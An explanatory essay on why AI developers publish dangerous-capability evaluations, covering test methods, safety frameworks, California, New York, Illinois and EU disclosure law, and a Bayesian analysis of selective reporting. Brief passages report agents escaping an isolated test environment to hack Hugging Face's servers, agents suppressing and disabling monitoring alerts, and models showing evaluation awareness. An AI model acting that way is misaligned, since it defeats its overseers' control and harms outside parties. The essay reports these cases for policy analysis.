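# Public reporting of dangerous-capability evaluations: why AI developers disclose them and what the disclosure achieves

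## What are dangerous-capability evaluations, and where are their results published?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to catastrophic harm, such as helping a person make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or carrying out AI research with little human help. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a model. They publish many of the results alongside the model, in documents with names such as model card, system card and safety card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for writing these documents, calls them all model reports.

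The tests measure what a model can do, which may differ from what it does when asked. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still be able to answer them, and refusals can fail. Users find wordings that get round them (jailbreaks), and a thief who copied the model could run it without its filters. Developers therefore try to measure what a model could do with its protections off. Other tests measure how well the protections hold.

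### The main kinds of test

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a set scoring method. In the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, a model answers hard questions about research and laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio, an independent group that tests models for biological risk, gave the test to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, shortly before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model got about 61% right, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Benchmarks like this are easy to repeat across models, but a correct written answer does not guarantee a working experiment.

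An agentic task comes closer to the real activity. Testers give the model tools and a goal, then leave it to work through the steps. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers did not know about.

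Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people perform a task, while benchmarks and agentic tasks leave out the person who might misuse the model. Researchers recruit participants, often assign them at random to work with either the model or ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare the groups' performance. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic ran a controlled trial for its Claude 4 models to measure how much AI assistance helped with acquiring and planning a biological weapon. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the change in human capability that many safety policies address, but they require more people and time than a set of questions.

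In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to elicit sensitive ideas about existing and new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. The experts kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge and is still looking for an idea. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous, but it published the experts' overall conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

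### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers set the consequences of these scores in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Some developers are now legally required to publish one.

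A framework's reasoning starts from a threat model, an account of how an AI model could plausibly lead to catastrophe. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and automated AI research that speeds up AI development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Tracked Category" for each: Biological and Chemical, Cybersecurity, and AI Self-improvement.

The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI has two levels in each category, High and Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the definitions for biology and chemistry from OpenAI's framework. A model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it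 enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without human intervention.

OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it deploys a High model, with appropriate security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release it. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing a capability: training the model to refuse, filters that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. When OpenAI's staff concluded that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, they tightened the rules for using it inside the company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the stored model, monitoring of all internal use that involved tools, and a period of restricted access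 before wider internal use.

Deciding whether a test score means a model has reached a threshold takes judgement. Thresholds describe what people could do in the world, while tests score a model's answers, and no formula converts 61% on a virology benchmark into a novice's chance of growing a virus. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and determines whether a model has reached a level. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. This makes the decision easier to check, but also heavily dependent on the choice of benchmark.

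Readers also need a baseline, the performance of people or other systems, to interpret a score. The 61% on the virology test is nearly three times the 21.6% that experts scored. Another of SecureBio's tests uses a non-human baseline. An agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it, and its results are compared with the published ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, so it beat the originals in some cases.

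A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. METR found commitments to full elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. Safeguards can affect scores more than any other factor. SecureBio gave GPT-6.2 Astra a task in which an agent tries to get past the software that commercial DNA suppliers use to screen orders. A version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while versions with the full production safeguards refused every request. These results come from the same underlying model, so a reader who saw only one of them, without being told which version was tested, would misjudge either the model or the product.

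Last, a developer can state before testing what result would show that a model lacks the capability of concern. This is called a rule-out result. Suppose a company writes that a model scoring below the typical virologist could not give a novice meaningful help. If the model then scores 15%, the company can rule out that help, provided the elicitation was good and the threshold was set correctly. A score of 61% would rule nothing out, but it also wouldn't show that a novice using the model would succeed in a real laboratory. Some newer tests have no threshold. Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory project that would take weeks in a real facility and included changes to the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms. Turner quotes OpenAI as writing that it did "not yet have an indicative threshold" for what would be concerning.

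### From model cards to risk reports

Model reports were originally meant to expose systems that work well for most people but badly for some, rather than to address catastrophic risks. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers release each machine-learning model with a short document describing its intended use and its performance across different groups of people, for instance by sex, age or skin type. One of their worked examples was a system that detects smiles in photographs.

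Catastrophic-risk tests first appeared in the system cards of 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 card, published that March, still dealt with bias and harmful content, but it also covered help with weapons and cyberattacks. An outside group had also tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Later cards linked such tests to the thresholds in a framework. In April 2025, OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models with the first card under the current version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2025) reported that neither model reached the High threshold in any category.

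In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the new product as High in biology and chemistry. A year later, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treated three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became its first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. While a model is below High, the case for releasing it rests on the capability tests. Once it reaches High, the case rests on the safeguards, and the tests mainly establish how strong those safeguards have to be.

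In 2026 developers also began publishing risk reports. These come out periodically, whereas a model report accompanies the release of one model or a small family of models. A risk report argues how large the combined catastrophic risk from a developer's models is, including those its own staff use. The difference matters because a company may use a powerful model internally well before selling it, or may never sell it.

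Most of OpenAI's documents are on one website, *Deployment safety*. Recent entries include system cards for a cybersecurity version of GPT-6 and for an image generator, so not every system card is about catastrophic risk. Cards can change after release. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026; among other changes, it corrected a set of health-test scores after finding a misconfiguration and expanded on the limits of its alignment tests. Outside evaluators such as SecureBio publish their own accounts, as do some government AI safety or security institutes.

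### Inside a current report

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November with the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, is fairly typical of system cards. It opens with a change log, a safety overview, a short account of the training data and a section on how OpenAI uses the models internally. The dangerous-capability evaluations come next, in the Preparedness Assessment, which is arranged by Tracked Category and, within each category, by the threshold that the tests address. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a long commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the verdicts.

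| Tracked Category | Thresholds with their own group of tests | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and Chemical | High and Critical | Both models High |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Both models Critical |
| AI Self-Improvement | High | Astra High, Sol below High |

The middle column shows which levels OpenAI thought it still needed to test for. Cybersecurity has no tests for High, a level that OpenAI's models had already reached in July. In AI self-improvement, the open question was whether the models reached High, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released to the public. Biology is the only category with tests for both High and Critical, and its verdict depends on the models falling short of Critical. Mowshowitz reads the scores as a slight decline on the High tests and a small gain on the Critical ones. He doubts that the models belong at Critical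 but is not confident that they don't.

Each category also has a group of "additional informational assessments", separate from the groups for the thresholds. Biology alone takes up about sixteen pages. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI labels exploratory, the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics. A biologist may learn a good deal from results like these about where the models are heading, but it is harder to say what score should change a decision.

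The next part covers safeguards. It begins with threat modelling, an account of who might do what with the model, although the tests that depend on this account appear earlier. OpenAI then covers safety training, resistance to jailbreaks, protection against distillation (training a rival model on this one's outputs) and security controls. Later chapters cover the models' general behaviour and alignment, that is, whether they act as their developers intend. These chapters also bear on the capability results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI reports more signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

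### Good reporting and good testing

A card with all these parts can still mislead. A developer could document every detail of a hacking benchmark, including the number of tasks, the grading method and the spread of scores over repeated runs, but the test would still be poor if the model had seen the solutions in training. A card with little detail can also rest on excellent work. For its o3 model, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice format of ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory protocols, with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but point out that outsiders cannot follow them unless the developer documents them well.

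For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to assess the quality of reporting, not the evaluations themselves. A report that meets such a standard gives outsiders enough detail to judge the tests, and they may still find that the tests were bad.

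## Why do developers publish the results, and what obliges them to?

Developers published dangerous-capability results for almost three years before any American law required it. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card appeared in March 2023, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers now publish partly because the law requires it, but much of what a current system card contains goes beyond those requirements.

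### The reasons developers give

In their frontier safety frameworks, developers often promise to publish results and explain why. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to release results for major deployments, in order to promote "public awareness of the state of frontier AI capabilities". The release should cover the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each Tracked Category and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. For a model past the High threshold, OpenAI also promises information about safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise, for instance "to protect intellectual property or safety".

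Anthropic's stated reason has more to do with accountability. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, it promised in October 2024 to release key information, except "sensitive details", about how it evaluates and deploys its models. It did so partly "to enable examination of our actions" and to inform the debate about regulation. In February 2026, version 3 added risk reports every three to six months.

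Meta said in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 that it hoped openness about its approach would encourage research into better ways of evaluating AI and measuring its risks. The tests are new, and specialists disagree about which ones are good. Publishing a test lets researchers who didn't build it criticise, copy and improve it.

Publication can also serve as a warning. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected coming models to reach its High capability level in biology. A month later, ChatGPT agent became the first model it treated as having reached that level. Companies that sell synthetic DNA and agencies that watch for outbreaks can use a warning like this to prepare.

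These purposes require different amounts of detail. The public needs little more than the verdict to be warned, but needs the evidence behind it, including evidence that embarrasses the company, to hold the developer accountable. Other researchers need the methods. The exceptions therefore reduce public awareness only a little but could greatly weaken accountability, because the developer itself decides which details are too sensitive to release.

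### Pledges to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more joined that September. The companies agreed to publish a report with every significant new model, covering its limitations, its effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing and safety evaluations. This explicitly included evaluations of dangerous capabilities, as far as a company could responsibly disclose the results. The commitments applied to models more powerful than those then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

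The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including xAI, Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each agreed to write a frontier safety framework and to be publicly transparent about its implementation. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were still supposed to share more detailed information with trusted parties, including their home governments.

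Under the Seoul exception, a company weighs commercial harm against public benefit, which is a stricter test than Anthropic's "sensitive details". But the company does the weighing itself, and nobody else sees what it considered. The Seoul text is looser than the White House pledge in one respect, because it ties transparency to the framework as a whole and does not list what a report on each new model must contain. Neither set of commitments came with a penalty, so a company that released a model with a late report, or none, risked only criticism.

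### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature gave reasons much like the companies' own. In the law's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, legislators argued that information about frontier capabilities would strengthen public trust and that transparency can advance accountability and competition. They acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

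The duties depend on the size of the model and the company. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must include seven items, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

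Those come in only for large developers. They have to publish a frontier safety framework, review it at least once a year, and explain any material change within 30 days of making it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and tests capability thresholds, how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from internal use. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of:

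- the catastrophic-risk assessments that it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- how far third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies SB 53, which sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. The law does not mention elicitation, baselines or rule-out results, so a few paragraphs would probably be enough, far less than the biology section of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card.

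Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. This definition includes most of the risks in developers' own threat models. It does not list automated AI research, though such research could lead to one of the listed incidents.

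SB 53 requires developers to publish test results only for models they deploy, which means models they make available to a third party. A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing its test results. It must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, as are the reports that developers must file on critical safety incidents. From 2027, the public will get an annual digest of the incidents, anonymised and aggregated.

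The computing power used to train a model is also only a rough measure of its ability. A very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not need a transparency report. The legislature anticipated this problem and told California's Department of Technology to recommend any needed updates to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

### False statements and penalties

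SB 53 also applies to statements that developers aren't required to make. No frontier developer may say anything materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it handles them. Nor may large developers mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably protect a company that underestimated a model because its test was weaker than anyone realised. It would be much harder to claim if a company reported that a test had ruled out a dangerous capability when its own staff knew the test was broken.

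A large developer that breaks these rules, fails to publish a required document or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. The maximum for one violation is just under 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but this penalty does not apply to them.

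California's requirement that a company follow its own framework may matter more than the size of the penalty. Companies used to be able to quietly abandon their frameworks. Now the state can enforce a framework for as long as it is in force, though the company may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. These employees are often the only people who can know that a published account of a test leaves out something important.

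SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, makes them disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies some means of checking. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains the choice not to prescribe specific tests as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Rules written early may entrench the wrong practices, and rules written late may leave people exposed to serious harm. On this account, the published results are partly evidence for drafting later laws, which is another reason it matters whether the summaries contain information legislators can use.

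### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a set of negotiated amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's reporting duties almost word for word, along with the ban on misleading statements. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider further publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. New York can therefore ask for more detail later without a new statute, while SB 53 gives no California agency that power.

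The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further. It repeats the California duties, calls for machine-readable summaries, and adds an annual audit. For the audit, a large developer must hire an independent third party with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

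The auditor checks compliance. An audit could establish that a company ran every test its framework promised and described the results honestly, since the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the promised tests were good ones.

New York's legislature had originally passed an audit requirement too. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that it was dropped during months of negotiation in which industry had a heavy influence. In Illinois, the Daily Herald reported, much of the technology industry lobbied against the bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. A company that already publishes long system cards has something to gain from a law that makes its competitors publish as well.

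In the European Union, the AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finalized in July 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on safety and security, concerns the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

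The Code's "Model Report", which is quite different from a system card, explains in detail how a company assessed a model's systemic risks and why it considers them acceptable. A signatory sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time it puts the model on the European market. Signatories have to publish only a summarised version of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summary of a Model Report should include a high-level description of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The Code's drafters, writing on artificialintelligenceact.eu, called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world but admitted that it involved difficult trade-offs.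 The Code may give European officials more information than anyone in California gets without giving the European public more than Californians get.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results with each new frontier model | $1 million per violation |
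| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in January 2028 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, through the Code | Duties since August 2025 | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary for managing systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

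The European penalties are by far the largest, but they have only just become available. Under the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026 and for models already on the market a year later. The Illinois law also takes effect in stages. Developers have until 2028 to prepare for its audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the first published audit report is more than a year away.

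### Early tests of enforcement

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and, according to its chief executive Sam Altman, the company's first to reach High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the capacity to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had included this interpretation in the model's system card, where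 it also reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The dispute then became about the quality of an evaluation. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its staff's judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the framework's wording unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

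Without the published framework and system card, the Midas Project would have had no commitment to cite and no test to dispute. But the case also shows how much discretion a company has when it writes and interprets the rule and designs the test for whether it applies. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires, at minimum, that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

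A much larger case began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that the agents had escaped.

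The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance statute. Both are far older than SB 53, and neither depends on how much computation went into training a model. The Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices in general, so a developer's claims about its testing carried legal risk before California passed a specific rule for them. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state wants money as well as an order to stop the risky conduct. The profits that Bonta wants OpenAI to give up could far exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty.

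OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him on the detailed technical and independent reports that OpenAI published after the incident. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### What a developer gains and risks by publishing

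Bonta's case relies partly on what OpenAI chose to reveal. According to Boone, the attorney general cited OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as an OpenAI research report which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A general counsel at another AI company could reasonably conclude that disclosing such findings gives evidence to opponents in court. Yet Bonta also complains of a "lack of transparency" that hides the true extent of the violations, so silence would not have been safe either. The lowest-risk document for a developer may be one that covers every required heading in careful, general terms.

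Concern for reputation encourages companies to disclose more, but perhaps only up to a point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the effects of their products. Five of the most important (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues conjecture that large firms want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. The rankings fit this conjecture, though five companies in one year are weak evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclose much the same items, but imitation could explain that as easily as a shared calculation. If the conjecture is right, naming the worst performers can get them to disclose more, but companies already in the middle will need some other incentive to improve their reports.

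That pressure might come from customers. In the Index, companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than those that sell to consumers, and the top three all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model has reason to ask how the developer trained and tested it, but much less reason to ask about biological weapons. The people who would suffer in an attack are mostly not the developer's customers, so demand from buyers is likely to produce good information on reliability and privacy sooner than on catastrophic risk.

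Publishing evaluation results can also help competitors. A detailed account of elicitation may reveal techniques that make a model more useful as well as more dangerous, and rivals can use a frank list of failures in their sales material. xAI raised a similar concern about training data in December 2025, when it sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also claims that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment. Sokhansanj, in a commentary on the case, observes that companies could raise the same arguments against other transparency rules. The trade-secret argument looks weaker for evaluation results,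 because they are a less natural trade secret than a dataset and SB 53 already allows redactions to protect trade secrets. The free-speech argument would apply more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the suit and published their data summaries.

METR has raised a different worry, that a duty to disclose findings gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. SB 53 shows how this could happen. A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducts under its framework, which it writes itself. Suppose its staff think of a new test that might reveal a dangerous ability. If the model does badly, the company has only spent some money. If the model does well, the company may have crossed one of its own thresholds and owe expensive safeguards. It can no longer say in good faith that it knows of no such ability, and a prosecutor may one day read the result. A company that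 never runs the test avoids all of this and can truthfully report that it found no evidence of danger.

Several things work against the incentive. A developer needs to know what its models can do to sell them and to protect its own systems, and many of the same tests serve both purposes. The good-faith exception covers only statements that were reasonable, and a reassuring statement from a company that had avoided an obvious test might not qualify. The complaint against OpenAI treats missed warning signs as part of the alleged wrongdoing. Developers also run some tests that no threshold requires, such as the exploratory biology tests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card.

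It is hard to know how much these matter, because a test that nobody ran does not appear in a system card. The Illinois audit will not help much. An auditor with full access to a developer's documents can find out that the company skipped a test it had promised, but a company that expects an audit can promise fewer tests.

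## What can outsiders infer from a published result, or from silence?

A reader of a system card usually can't repeat the tests in it, because the questions may be secret or the model version private. Also, nobody outside the company knows which tests its staff ran but didn't report. Whether publication gives the public grounds for trust depends on how much a careful reader can infer from the published results and from what the company left out.

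### The trust argument

McCaslin and colleagues expect better reporting to increase public trust in the safety claims that developers base on their evaluations. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. A developer knows far more than anyone else about what its models can do.
2. The developer profits from a reassuring answer, so outsiders should not simply take its word that a model is safe.
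3. Published test results give outsiders evidence that they can judge for themselves.
4. People who can judge the evidence will trust the developers that deserve it and distrust the others.

Publishing test results therefore gives the public good grounds for trusting some developers and distrusting others.

Developers know more than outsiders about what their models can do, and they have a stake in what evaluations find. Published results are meant to let outsiders judge for themselves instead of taking the developer's word, but that is difficult when the results come from the developer.

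The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long criticised the assumption that openness produces trust. In her half of O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, a British Academy briefing about corporations, she argues for "well placed trust and well placed mistrust" rather than "more trust". Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded them of billions, and trusting him more would not have helped them. To place trust well, people must judge whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Transparency only puts content in the public domain, and she writes that people with less time or knowledge too often cannot find, understand or assess it.

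By that standard, a system card does well on access, since anyone can download it. A biologist can understand most of the biology chapter. Assessing the card is harder. To judge the developer's honesty, for instance, a reader would want to know who ran each test and who paid them. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier AI systems from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each of several topics. The average score for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid was 0.15.

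O'Neill also thinks openness can make people less honest. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, quoted in the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance*, she warns that people who know their words will become public "may massage the truth", and that bland reports may replace frank ones. A developer's staff have reason to write that way if they expect a rival's sales team or a state prosecutor to read the card, though nobody has measured how often they do.

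The useful question is how much a published result should change a reasonable reader's mind. A poll showing that people trust AI companies more after reading system cards would not answer that question.

### How far a pass should reassure

Bayes' rule gives the answer when the probabilities are known. It takes the chance that a model has a dangerous capability before the test (the prior) and revises it in light of the result:

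P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models have the capability, so the prior is 20%. The test correctly passes 90% of the 800 harmless models, or 720. It also detects the capability in 90% of the 200 models that have it, so the other 20 pass. Of the 740 models that pass, 20 have the capability, so a pass lowers the probability from 20% to about 2.7%.

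Now suppose the testers used weak elicitation, giving each model few attempts and poor tools, and so caught only 40% of the capable models. Then 120 capable models pass along with the same 720 harmless ones, and a passing model has a 14.3% chance of being capable.

Selective reporting does damage even when the test is good. Suppose the company runs the stronger test three times, independently, and may publish any pass on its own. A capable model will pass at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. A harmless model almost always will. The chance that a model with a published pass is capable is now 6.4%, more than twice as high as after a single honest run. If the company had to publish all three results and all three were passes, the chance would fall to about 0.03%. (Independence is a generous assumption, since repeated runs of one test tend to share its flaws.)

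| What the company did | Capable models with a pass to publish (of 200) | Harmless models with a pass to publish (of 800) | Chance that a model with a published pass is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test, run once | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Strong test, run three times, any pass published | 54.2 | 799.2 | 6.4% |
| Weak elicitation, run once | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |
| Weak elicitation, run three times, any pass published | 187.2 | 799.2 | 19.0% |

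The company could publish the same sentence, "the model passed," in all four cases. In the last case the reader learns almost nothing, since their estimate that the model is capable falls only from 20% to 19%. Readers with a different prior would get different percentages, but the strength of the evidence would be the same. A pass on the strong test divides the odds that the model is capable by 9, while a pass with weak elicitation divides them by only 1.5.

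Readers can learn little from a score published without its method, even if the developer is honest, because they have to average over the methods it might have used. A reader who thinks a single strong test and a single weak one are equally likely should put the chance at 8.9%. This gives a careful developer less credit than it earned and a careless one more. Strong elicitation also costs more and is more likely to produce an unwelcome result, so a developer that publishes bare scores has little reason to pay for it.

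McCaslin and colleagues cite research which found that companies sometimes tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark. They say developers could be similarly selective with safety tests, where the company would prefer a low score. They also criticise reports that give results only for models with safeguards switched on.

Companies in older industries have gone much further. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. The measurements were real, but the cars would have passed whether or not they were clean on the road, so a pass was no evidence that they were. According to McCaslin and colleagues, the drug company Merck deliberately obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug was pulled from the market, which exposed many patients to heart risks.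 Neither case is evidence about how any AI developer behaves, but both companies answered to regulators with far more power to demand data than anyone has over AI companies.

### When silence should count as bad news

A company may publish nothing. In separate papers from 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to think this silence would not last. If a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it, buyers will assume the worst if it stays silent, so nearly every seller will disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

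Suppose five developers have measured the risk from their own models and scored 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, where a higher score means more risk. Outsiders know these scores but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average, 30, for each. The developers at 10 and 20 look worse than they are, so they publish. The average of the other three is 40, so the developer at 30 publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 45, so the developer at 40 also publishes. Outsiders can then work out that the one silent developer scored 50.

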